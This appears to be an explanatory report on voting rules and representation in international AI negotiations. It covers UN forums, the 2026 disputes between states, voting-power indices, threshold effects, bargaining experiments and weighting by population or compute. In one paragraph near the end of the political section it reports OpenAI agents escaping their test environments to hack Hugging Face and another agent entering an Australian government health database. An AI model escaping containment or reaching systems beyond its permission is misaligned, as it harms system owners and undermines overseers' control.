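# Representation and voting weights of states, firms and populations in international AI negotiations

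## Who negotiates the rules for frontier AI?

International negotiations on artificial intelligence (AI) are talks in which governments try to agree on common rules for building and using AI systems. Much of this diplomacy now concerns frontier AI (the most capable AI models of the day) and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). The talks take place in parallel at the United Nations (UN), at a series of AI summits, in a new organisation based in Shanghai, and in direct meetings between the United States and China. Every forum has rules on who may take part and how much each participant counts in a decision. These rules are contentious because the participants are so unequal. The United States and China hold most of the world's compute, a few companies build the leading models, and most people live in countries with little compute and few, if any, leading models.

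The subject has moved quickly to the centre of UN politics. When national leaders and ministers gave their yearly speeches to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, five delegations had raised it. (A delegation is the team that negotiates and votes for one government.)

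### States, firms and populations

Only states have the full set of rights to sign treaties, vote in the bodies they belong to, and speak there. The European Union and some other organisations founded by states can also sign certain treaties, using powers that their member governments gave them.

Firms have much of the compute and most of the technical knowledge, but they can't sign treaties or vote in the UN. They can lobby delegations in private and speak when governments invite them. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke at the UN Security Council in September 2026. A treaty binds companies only indirectly, through governments that accept its obligations, write them into national law, and enforce that law against companies on their territory. An international limit on training runs would therefore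 depend heavily on the governments that host the data centres.

Populations have no seat or vote of their own and cannot sign agreements. Governments represent them, whether or not they elected those governments. Civil-society groups and academics also take part in some meetings. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the participants in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Proposals to give populations more weight would usually give more votes to the governments of populous states. This differs from giving weight to the people themselves, because a single delegation would cast all of a country's votes even if its people disagreed sharply.

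### Making a treaty and losing a vote

People discussing global AI rules often fail to distinguish between governments negotiating a treaty and governments voting in an existing body.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the usual steps for making a treaty. Delegations negotiate a text, and an international conference then adopts it by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state. Each government then decides whether to sign and, in most cases, whether to ratify, which means confirming its consent, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty takes effect among the consenting states once it meets the conditions in its text, commonly a minimum number of ratifications. It creates no obligations for states that do not join.

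Votes at a conference can shape what a treaty requires, but each state decides whether to be bound by it. For example, if 150 states adopt a treaty capping the compute that a developer may use to train one model, and the two states with the largest data centres decline to ratify it, the cap does not apply to those data centres.

A state that joins a standing body consents in advance to its decision procedure, and the other members can then outvote it. The effect of losing a vote depends on the body's powers. Under the UN Charter, every member has agreed to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, so a council of fifteen governments can bind all 193. The General Assembly can only make recommendations on AI policy. In November 2026, one of its committees approved the Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, which placed no duty on the 57 states that voted against it. The draft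 goes to the full Assembly in December, as Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported, and would still be only a recommendation if adopted.

So a state can lose a vote without incurring an obligation, and it can avoid an obligation by never joining. This limits what redistributing votes could achieve.

### Ways of counting

Under *one state, one vote*, every member has a single vote whatever its size. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same voting weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

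*Weighted voting* gives some members more votes than others. In the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, a member's votes depend mainly on the money it has paid in. Votes could instead be based on population, compute, or anything else the members can agree to measure.

The *threshold* is the share of votes that a proposal needs to pass. If 150 states cast one vote each, a simple majority is 76 votes and a two-thirds threshold is 100. A higher threshold protects more members from decisions they oppose, and for the same reason it lets a smaller group block everyone else.

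A *veto* is one member's right to block a decision alone. In the Security Council, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each defeat a substantive proposal by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it.

*Consensus* means that a text passes without a vote because no delegation formally objects. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI this way in March 2024. Consensus is weaker than unanimous support, since a delegation that dislikes a text may keep quiet rather than stand alone. In the Assembly, an objection leads to a vote, but in a body that can act only by consensus, it blocks the text, so every member in effect has a veto.

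A *bloc* is a group of members that agree beforehand to vote or bargain as one. If the 27 governments of the European Union agree on a position before a vote in the Assembly, they cast all 27 votes the same way.

### The forums in late 2026

No forum has general authority over frontier AI. The table sets out the main ones, who takes part, and how each reaches a decision.

| Forum | Who sits there | How it decides | Position in late 2026 |
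|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly and its main committees | All 193 UN members | One state, one vote. Committees decide by simple majority; the full Assembly needs two thirds on important questions. Many texts pass by consensus. AI resolutions only recommend. | The full Assembly takes up the committee's AI draft in December |
| UN Security Council | Five permanent members and ten that the Assembly elects for two years | Nine votes in favour and, on matters of substance, no permanent member against. Decisions can bind all UN members. | Held a briefing on frontier AI risk on 23 September |
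| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN members, with civil society, academics and others taking part | Discussion, with a summary by the co-chairs. It makes no binding rules. | Second meeting: New York, 3–4 May 2027 |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts whom the Assembly appoints and who serve in a personal capacity | The experts assess evidence. They make no rules for states. | Preliminary report came out in July |
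| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that join; 29 signed the founding agreement | Its founding agreement governs its members and cannot bind other states. | Signing took place in Shanghai on 16 July |
| AI summits | Governments that the host invites, with firms and researchers | Declarations that each government may endorse or decline | Next: Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 |
| United States–China talks | Two governments | Both must agree | Second round due in November |

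Of the UN bodies, the Security Council has the strongest powers and the narrowest membership. France called the Council's briefing, arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The Center on International Cooperation describes the briefing as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. But it was only a briefing, and the two states with the most compute can each veto any substantive resolution that follows.

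The World AI Cooperation Organization is the newest of the intergovernmental bodies. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founding members, and China's foreign minister signed for the host country. The summits are even less structured, with no permanent membership and no power over governments that disagree with the result. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration.

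The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade consultations in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month the two presidents agreed to continue it. Under the White House's timetable, the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

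Much of this arrangement was still unsettled two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had announced a separate date for the next round, and that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what kind of incident would require a warning. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither subject.

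Presidents Xi and Trump then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum safeguards, but the Chinese account mentions no such agreement, so the report is weak evidence that one exists. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the second round of the dialogue as due that month.

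### The dispute of autumn 2026

Many governments outside the leading AI powers used the September meetings in New York to object to their place in these arrangements. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, telling the General Assembly that AI needed "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in the rules. At the Security Council, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Dunya News also reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, believed developing nations should have an equal voice.

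They agreed less about what the rules should contain. Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. Bangladesh wanted technology transfer and affordable access, and South Korea proposed a global AI hub so that no country would miss the basic benefits. Nigeria's vice president, delivering his president's statement, refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia". Argentina's president opposed any regulation in advance. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models and strategies. Finland and Norway issued a separate appeal, supported by 22 leaders at its launch, for independent evaluation, testing before release, and study of a possible international institution.

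These speeches are good evidence that many governments want more influence, but they offer little evidence of a common programme. A reform that shifted votes towards developing countries would not by itself settle how strict the rules became. None of the statements in Jahangir and Hendrix's round-up proposes allocating votes by population, and Mottley's wording fits the equality of states much better. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has one of the 193 votes in the Assembly and would have almost no voting power if votes were weighted by population.

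Pakistan raised a more specific worry about "pacing", the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development, which AI company employees and some company leaders had called for over the summer and autumn of 2026. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that his government took these calls seriously, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He warned that a small number of countries or companies could control access to the technology. For example, a rule that stopped all new training above a certain scale would let today's leading developers keep the models they already have while preventing others from training comparable ones. Whether a pacing agreement had this effect would depend on its terms, including who could grant exceptions.

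The states with the most compute have answered these demands differently. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", and in November Trump rejected global regulation of AI, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. China's foreign ministry has backed the UN as the main channel while continuing talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's support for a universal forum does not commit it to any rule the forum might produce.

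Either state can stay outside a treaty it dislikes and go on training models with its own chips. Negotiation theorists call what a party gets without an agreement its *fallback*, and on frontier AI these two have far better fallbacks than Barbados or Bangladesh. Weaker states also have some leverage. The Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa both linked AI to the minerals they produce, though cobalt helps a producer bargain only if buyers cannot easily find it elsewhere.

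Staying outside a treaty also carries risks for powerful states, because AI incidents cross borders. The Center on International Cooperation reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, escaped their test environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health statistics database. Refusing a treaty does not protect a government from another country's models, which probably helps explain why Washington and Beijing were willing to set up a warning channel while remaining far apart on global rules.

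## How much influence does a vote share give?

If governments set up an AI body that could outvote its members, a member's number of votes would be a poor guide, on its own, to its influence. Under simple majority, a state with 51 per cent of the votes decides every question, and the members holding the other 49 per cent have no influence. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) notes that from 1958 to 1973 Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the council of the European Economic Community, but its vote could never change a result.

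A member's influence depends on how often its vote is *decisive*, meaning that the proposal passes with it and fails without it if all other votes stay the same. The Banzhaf index and the Shapley–Shubik index are two standard measures based on this idea.

### Counting decisive votes

Suppose a body has three members: A with 50 votes, B with 49 and C with 1. A proposal needs 51 of the 100 votes to pass. The members who vote yes form a *coalition*, which, unlike a bloc, requires no agreement beforehand. Three coalitions reach the threshold: A with B (99 votes), A with C (51), and all three together (100). B and C together have 50 votes, one too few.

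John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, published his method in 1965. The procedure is to list the winning coalitions, remove each member in turn, and check whether the rest still have enough votes. In the coalition of A and B, the proposal fails if either leaves, so both are decisive. The same is true of A and C. When all three vote yes, only A is decisive, because A can lose either partner and still win with the other. Of the five decisive positions, A has three and B and C have one each, so their Banzhaf shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

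For member *i* in a body of *n* members, the formula is

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

where ηᵢ is the number of winning coalitions in which *i* is decisive.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different count eleven years earlier, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). In their model, members back a proposal one after another, and the member whose votes bring the total to the threshold is *pivotal*. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal. Three members can be ordered in six ways.

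| Order | Running total of votes | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four orders and B and C in one each, so the shares are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. With many members nobody would write out every order, and the formula does the same work:

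φᵢ = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every losing coalition that would win if *i* joined it, and *s* is the number of members in that coalition. The expression *s*! ("*s* factorial") is the number of ways to order *s* members. Each term is therefore the fraction of all orders in which that coalition comes first, *i* comes next and everyone else follows. For A, the coalitions are B alone, C alone, and B with C, which contribute 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6. Banzhaf's method gives all three the same weight, so A scores slightly lower on it.

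On either index, 49 votes give no more influence than one, because A needs either B or C to pass a proposal, and B and C can pass nothing without A.

The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices measure somewhat different things, although people often treat them as competing measures of the same thing. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, distinguish influence over whether a proposal passes, which Banzhaf was concerned with, from the share of a fixed prize that a member can expect when the winners divide it, which is how the Shapley–Shubik index is usually interpreted. A cap on training runs would affect every state, including those that voted against it, so there is no prize for the winners to divide and the Banzhaf approach seems the better fit. The Shapley–Shubik index would be more suitable if an AI body shared out money or access to chips.

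Banzhaf's count also yields a probability. For each member, the other two can vote in four ways. A is decisive in three of the four, and B and C are each decisive in one. If the other two each voted by tossing a coin, A would be decisive three quarters of the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. Felsenthal and Machover trace this version to Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist who worked it out in 1946 with the new United Nations in mind, and whose work Banzhaf later reinvented.

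Penrose also showed that a member's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half its chance of being decisive. This is 7/8 for A and 5/8 for each of the others. Even a member that is never decisive gets the result it voted for half the time, by luck, so a government cannot judge its influence by counting how often it was on the winning side.

The two indices are similar in many bodies, but they diverge when there is one large member and many small ones, as there would roughly be in a global body with weighted votes. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculates both indices for a simple-majority vote in which one member has 20 per cent of the votes and 200 small members have equal shares of the rest. The large member's share of power is about 25 per cent on the Shapley–Shubik index and 98 per cent on the Banzhaf index.

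The second figure is so high because the index treats each vote as a coin toss. If 200 small members each toss a coin, their yes votes will nearly always come to about 40 per cent of the total, so the large member's 20 per cent decides the outcome. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index for bodies like this, citing earlier work in which the Shapley–Shubik index understated the influence of the largest shareholders. A negotiator could quote either number in good faith, so a claim about a state's "real" power is hard to assess without knowing which index it uses.

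### Moving the threshold

If the weights stay the same but the threshold rises from 51 to 67, about two thirds, A and C no longer have enough votes together. Only two coalitions can win: A with B, and all three together. A and B are decisive in both, and C is decisive in neither. On either index, power becomes 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C. B used to have the same power as C and now has the same power as A.

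In fact the shift happens as soon as the threshold reaches 52. A further one occurs at 100, where every member has a veto.

| Threshold | Winning coalitions, out of 8 possible | Banzhaf shares (A, B, C) | Shapley–Shubik shares (A, B, C) | Chance of being decisive (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 4/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 52 to 99 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
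| 100 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

The threshold therefore matters as much as the weights. At 51, B's 48 extra votes give it no more influence than C, but raising the threshold to 52 doubles B's chance of being decisive. In a negotiation over a new body, a government could give up votes in public and recover the influence through a much less noticed clause on majorities.

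When the threshold rises from 51 to 100, in the last row of the table, C is decisive exactly as often as before, a quarter of the time. Its share of power grows from 1/5 to 1/3 only because A has lost so much. Felsenthal and Machover complain that researchers often mistakenly compare shares under two rules as if the total amount of power stayed the same. The body also becomes much less able to act. With coin-toss voting, it would pass one proposal in eight instead of three in eight. That might suit a government that mainly wants to block proposals, but not one that wants binding limits on frontier AI, whatever its share of power.

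The effect of a threshold is hard to guess from the weights. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, give the example of four members with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes under simple majority (15 of 29). Any two of the first three can win, so those three have equal power and the fourth is never decisive. If the threshold rises to 16, the members with 9 and 6 votes can no longer win together without the fourth member, whose Banzhaf share rises from zero to 1/12. The share of the member with 12 votes also rises, from 1/3 to 5/12. Adding one vote to the threshold therefore gives the smallest member some power here, whereas it removed all of the smallest member's power in the earlier example.

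Petróczy suggests choosing the threshold to bring power into line with vote shares, since members usually find it harder to renegotiate weights. For the 191 members of the International Monetary Fund, power matches vote shares most closely at a threshold of 58 or 59 per cent. This adjustment does not address whether the vote shares themselves are fair.

### What people do when they bargain

Real negotiators might ignore this arithmetic and treat a member with more votes as entitled to more, and there is some evidence that they do. The sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961 that partners in a winning coalition divide the gains in proportion to the votes each one brings, and that whoever assembles the coalition picks the smallest partner whose votes are enough to win. Political scientists call this Gamson's law. Studies of coalition governments support the first part, finding that a party's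 share of cabinet posts tends to follow its share of the coalition's seats.

In *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2004) test the law in the laboratory. They first review an experiment of their own in which groups of three players, holding 45, 45 and 9 votes, divided $30 by majority vote. A random draw chose one player to propose a split, the group voted, and a rejection led to a new draw. Sessions for first-time players had 12 to 15 subjects, some of whom came back for a second session.

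Any two players had a majority, so nine votes were as useful as 45. Under Gamson's law, partners split the money in proportion to their votes, so a 45-vote player would take 83 per cent in a coalition with the nine-vote player. In two-player coalitions, experienced 45-vote proposers kept 57 per cent, close to the 55 per cent that proposers kept in a comparison group with equal votes. They gave a nine-vote partner 42 per cent on average and a 45-vote partner 43 per cent.

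In the second experiment, three players with 2, 2 and 1 votes instead took turns demanding part of $50, until two players who together held a majority had made compatible demands. The main versions, including one with equal votes, involved 102 first-time and 45 experienced players. When everyone kept what they won, experienced one-vote players got 49 per cent of the money in two-player coalitions, compared with the 33 per cent that Gamson's law predicts.

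In another version, two-vote players kept only half of what they won, as if they had to share it with a colleague. Fairness therefore favoured larger claims by these players, which gave Gamson's law a better chance of holding. One-vote players got 42 per cent at first, but 46 per cent once the players had experience. The law also predicts that the one-vote player, as the cheapest partner, will belong to every two-member coalition, but among experienced players it belonged to only about two thirds of them.

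The evidence for Gamson's law from cabinet posts is probably weaker than it looks. Fréchette and colleagues ran a regression like those in the cabinet studies on data from their laboratory experiment. The result supported the law, even though the players had not behaved as it requires. The usual analysis ignores which partners get into the coalition. Still, a laboratory result cannot show how ministers actually bargain.

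Two more experiments tested the indices directly, each with 160 subjects recruited from undergraduates at the University of Nottingham. Groups divided 120 points, and every subject played ten times in changing groups and roles. There were three games:

- In the *veto* game, a strong player has three votes and two weak players have two each, with a threshold of five. The strong player needs one partner and nobody can win without it, so this is the 50–49–1 example in another form.
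- In the *symmetric* game the votes are the same but the threshold is four, and any two players can win.
- In the *enlarged* game a newcomer with one vote joins, and the threshold is five of the eight votes.

Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005), in *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, let players post, amend and accept proposals freely. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, had every player submit a proposal, picked one at random and put it to a group vote. The table gives average points per player over all ten plays, with the average for the last four in brackets.

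| Game and player | Banzhaf prediction | Shapley–Shubik prediction | Montero and colleagues | Drouvelis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto: strong | 72 | 80 | 80.6 (91.1) | 69.5 (78.7) |
| Veto: each weak | 24 | 20 | 19.7 (14.4) | 25.2 (20.6) |
| Symmetric: strong | 40 | 40 | 46.2 (47.2) | 41.4 (40.8) |
| Symmetric: each weak | 40 | 40 | 36.9 (36.4) | 38.9 (39.6) |
| Enlarged: strong | 50 | 50 | 59.7 (68.9) | 52.8 (51.0) |
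| Enlarged: each weak | 30 | 30 | 27.3 (25.1) | 29.8 (30.6) |
| Enlarged: newcomer | 10 | 10 | 5.6 (0.9) | 7.6 (7.7) |

The indices are good at predicting who gains and who loses, but less good at predicting how much. With free bargaining, the strong player in the enlarged game earned far more than either index predicted, and the newcomer got almost nothing. Procedure also made a considerable difference. In the veto game, the strong player earned about 11 points more when anyone could make a proposal at any time, which is more than the gap between the two indices. Any account of influence should therefore cover the rules on who may propose a text and when, as well as weights and thresholds.

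More surprisingly, a member can gain when another joins. Steven Brams and Paul Affuso had predicted this from the indices in 1976 and called it the paradox of new members. In one experiment, the strong player's earnings rose from 46 points in the symmetric game to 60 in the enlarged game. In the other, they rose from 41 to 53. The strong player gained even though the newcomer was useless to it as a partner, since the two together had only four votes, too few to win.

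Enlarging the symmetric game helps the strong player because the weak players, who could previously win together, now also need the newcomer, while the strong player still needs just one of them. Drouvelis and colleagues found the strong player in 85 per cent of the smallest winning coalitions after enlargement, up from 63 per cent. In the veto game, the weak players benefit from a newcomer because they can now win without the strong player. Their average earnings rose in both experiments. A government deciding whether to admit a new member to an AI body would have reason to recalculate its own power first, even if it kept all its votes.

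The players were students splitting small sums with strangers. Unlike the United States and China, they earned nothing if they failed to agree. An accepted split was also final. A later working paper by Changxia Ke and co-authors reports an experiment in which the winners could reopen the division. Greater voting strength then became a handicap, because a strong partner might use it to renegotiate. This setup seems closer to international politics than a split that a computer enforces.

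### States with known allies

The main objection to both indices is that they ignore which members tend to vote together. Banzhaf's method counts every coalition equally, as if each member tossed a fair coin, and Shapley and Shubik's counts equally every order in which members could join a coalition. In practice, some governments side with each other on almost everything, and others hardly ever do.

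Gelman and colleagues tested the coin-toss assumption against US and European election results and rejected it. If a million people voted by tossing coins, one side's share would land between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent about 95 times in 100, but large elections are seldom that close. In their data, the chance that a single vote decides an election is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters, rather than the 1/√*n* that coin tossing implies. The evidence concerns citizens rather than delegations, but there is little reason to expect governments with standing alliances to fit the assumption better.

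In the 50–49–1 example, C's power depends on how A's and B's votes are related. At a threshold of 51, C is decisive whenever A votes yes and B votes no. If A and B vote by coin toss, this happens a quarter of the time. If they are rivals who always take opposite sides, it happens half the time, and if they are allies who always agree, it never happens. The near-total power of Petróczy's large member, which has 20 per cent of the votes, likewise depends on the 200 small members splitting about evenly. If they all voted together, they would have 80 per cent and the large member would never be decisive.

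Defenders of the indices accept this point about actual votes but reply that they are judging a constitution, not forecasting a result. Felsenthal and Machover report that Banzhaf distinguished the power inherent in a rule from the power that members have in practice. Drafters who adjusted the weights to today's alliances would be writing those alliances into a treaty that may last for decades, even though the alliances can change within a few years. New York courts accepted the Banzhaf measure in cases on weighted voting in local government, according to Walther in *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value*.

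The reply works well for some results. At a threshold of 67, C has zero influence under any pattern of alliances, because its vote can never change the outcome. At 51, B and C could swap their votes without changing the outcome of any coalition. A drafter can check both facts before a treaty is signed, without a theory of how states behave. The figures in between, such as 3/5 or 98 per cent, depend on the coin tosses and deserve less trust.

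The standard formulas also leave out abstention, allowing only yes and no votes. Under the Security Council's rules, a permanent member that abstains does not block a resolution, so abstaining is a third choice with its own effect. Felsenthal and Machover found that almost all writers on voting power had misstated this rule. Abstention could matter for an AI resolution that the United States or China disliked but would not veto.

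The appeal to constitutions also does not fully answer Gelman and colleagues, because they were criticizing a constitutional argument. Penrose used the coin-toss model to conclude that countries in a world assembly should have votes in proportion to the square root of their populations. If the model exaggerates how often large electorates split evenly, it also exaggerates the influence of each voter in a large country, and the argument for giving populous states less than a proportional share of votes is much weaker.

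## What changes if votes follow people, states or compute?

The founders of an AI body could allocate votes in at least five ways: equally among states, by population, by the square root of population (Penrose's rule), by compute, or by members' financial contributions. The United States has 100 votes in every row of the table, so the other members are easy to compare with it.

| Basis for votes | India | China | United States | 27 EU states together | Tuvalu |
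|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2,700 | 100 |
| Population | 423 | 405 | 100 | 129 | 0.003 |
| Square root of population | 206 | 201 | 100 | 490 | 0.5 |
| Compute on the state's territory (early 2025) | under 5 | about 20 | 100 | about 6 | 0 |
| Money owed to the UN's regular budget | 5 | 91 | 100 | about 100 | 0.005 |

Worldometer's *most populous countries* gives India 1,477 million people in 2026 and the United States 349 million. India would therefore outweigh the United States by 4.2 to 1 if votes were proportional to population, and by about 2 to 1 if they were proportional to its square root. Population estimates vary too little between sources to matter here. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the U.S. population at 342.6 million in July, which would raise the first ratio to 4.3.

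The EU's position depends most on the method. It has 27 times as many votes as the United States if each state gets one vote, but only 1.3 times as many if votes are proportional to population. Its total in the square-root row is high because that method takes the square root of each member state's population separately, and the 27 roots add up to far more than the square root of the EU's total population. A single state with the EU's 450 million people would have 114 votes in that row instead of 490.

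Equal voting among states has a clear rationale, since a treaty binds Tuvalu just as it binds India, but it gives individuals very unequal weight. The 129 least populous UN members can form a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly, though they contain roughly 8 per cent of the world's people.

Population weighting would correct that, but it would disappoint some of the governments that asked in September for more say. Africa's 54 states hold 28 per cent of the votes in the Assembly. The continent has about 1.5 billion people, according to JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research institute, so its share would fall to about 18 per cent. Asia, with nearly 4.8 billion people, would have well over half, and India and China alone would have 35 per cent.

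The bottom row of the table uses the UN's scale of contributions for 2025 to 2027. The United States owes 22 per cent of the regular budget, the maximum for any member, while China owes about 20 per cent and India about 1.1 per cent. Governments now argue for a smaller share of the bill, but rich ones would start to argue for a larger share if it gave them more votes. Drafters would also need to decide whether to base votes on what members owe or what they pay, because the United States has often run up large arrears. Under the UN Charter, a member can lose its Assembly vote only once its arrears reach two years' worth of contributions.

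### Penrose's square root

Penrose set out his rule in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946). He wanted every citizen in the world to have the same chance of changing a decision, whatever the size of their country. In his model, people vote within each country, and a delegation then casts the national vote for the side that won.

In a country of five citizens who each toss a coin to vote yes or no, a given citizen decides the national result only when the other four split two against two. Four coins can land in 16 ways, and six of those are even splits, so the chance is 6/16, or 3/8.

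In a country of *n* citizens, where *n* is odd, the other *n* − 1 must split evenly. Writing *m* for half of *n* − 1, the chance is

(2*m*)! / (*m*! × *m*! × 2²ᵐ) ≈ √(2 / π*n*)

The approximation on the right comes from Stirling's formula for large factorials and is very accurate for whole countries. A citizen's chance of deciding the national vote is inversely proportional to the square root of the population, so each person in a country four times as large is half as likely to decide it. If everyone is counted as a voter, the chance is about 1 in 23,400 in the United States and 1 in 48,200 in India.

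Winning at home changes nothing in the world body unless the delegation's vote is also decisive there. Call the chance of that β. Because the model treats the two events as independent, a citizen's chance of deciding the final result is the product

√(2 / π*n*) × β

This product is the same everywhere only if β is proportional to √*n*. An Indian citizen has a little under half as much influence at home as an American does, so India's delegation should be decisive slightly more than twice as often as the American one.

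Strictly, the square-root rule concerns power, meaning how often a delegation's vote is decisive. Votes proportional to the square root of population give delegations power in the same proportion only if the threshold for passing a decision is set suitably. Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2006), in *Penrose Voting System and Optimal Quota*, derived a formula for a suitable threshold, which was about 62 per cent for the EU at the time.

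### When people in one country think alike

The coin-toss assumption is again the weak point, and a small change to it removes the square root. Suppose a proposal's popularity in each country is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The number of yes votes among the other *n* − 1 citizens is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to *n* − 1. Only one of these *n* possibilities is an even split, so a citizen has a 1/*n* chance of deciding the national vote. Equal influence now requires β to rise in proportion to *n*, so a delegation's power should be proportional to its country's population.

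Any smooth spread of popularity levels around one half gives the same dependence on 1/*n* as assuming that all levels are equally likely, with a different constant in front. Gelman and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real elections.

Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, reach a similar result by looking for the weights that do the most good overall. They argue that a delegation's weight should reflect how much its people, on balance, stand to gain or lose. If a proposal splits the people of both India and the United States 60 to 40, the majority leads by 295 million people in India and 70 million in the United States, again a ratio of 4.2 to 1. In their model, square-root weights are right if countries consist of many like-minded groups of a fixed size, so that larger countries have more groups. If every country instead has the same number of groups, and the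 groups grow with the population, the weights should be proportional to population.

Delegations negotiating a limit on training runs could choose any figure along a scale, which a yes-or-no vote represents poorly. Maaser and Napel (2007), in *Equal Representation in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, simulated choices of this kind. Each delegation takes the position of its median citizen, and the body adopts the position of the middle delegation after votes are weighted. The square root rule did well in these simulations, and Maaser and Napel thought it more robust than its critics had suggested.

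That conclusion holds only if citizens' opinions are independent. If they are, individual differences cancel out in a populous country, and its median opinion is very close to the middle of world opinion. India's delegation would often be the one in the middle for that reason alone, so fully proportional votes would reward its size twice. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2017) allows opinion to differ between whole countries. A large country is then about as likely as a small one to be far from the middle, so its size no longer gives it this advantage. Fairness then calls for power, measured on the Shapley–Shubik index, in proportion to population.

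Even very small differences in opinion between countries undermine the case for weighting votes by the square root of population. In a country of India's size, chance moves the median opinion by about one thirty-thousandth of the typical spread in individual opinions, and any national difference much larger than that is enough. Countries differ in income, in industry and in whether they build AI models, so differences of this size in their opinions on AI are almost certain.

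So proportional weights are the better choice if the aim is equal influence for individuals and each delegation follows the majority at home, though many don't. Square-root weights can still make sense as a compromise between states, because they give populous states more votes than equal weights would without giving India and China a third of the total. Governments may well settle on them for that reason, but Penrose's theorem does little to justify that compromise.

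### Weighting by compute

Weighting votes by compute is attractive for an AI body because a limit on training would need the cooperation of the states with the most data centres. But it is hard to decide whose compute it is. If an American cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents its chips to a developer in France, any of the three states could claim the compute.

- Crediting the *host* state gives the votes to Malaysia, which can send inspectors or cut the power.
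- Crediting the *owner's* state gives them to the United States, whose courts and regulators have authority over the company.
- Crediting the *user's* state gives them to France, at least until the rental ends and a customer in another country takes over.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) adds a further layer of control over compute, the nationality of the company that supplies the chips. Counting by supplier would give the United States most of the votes, because Nvidia is American.

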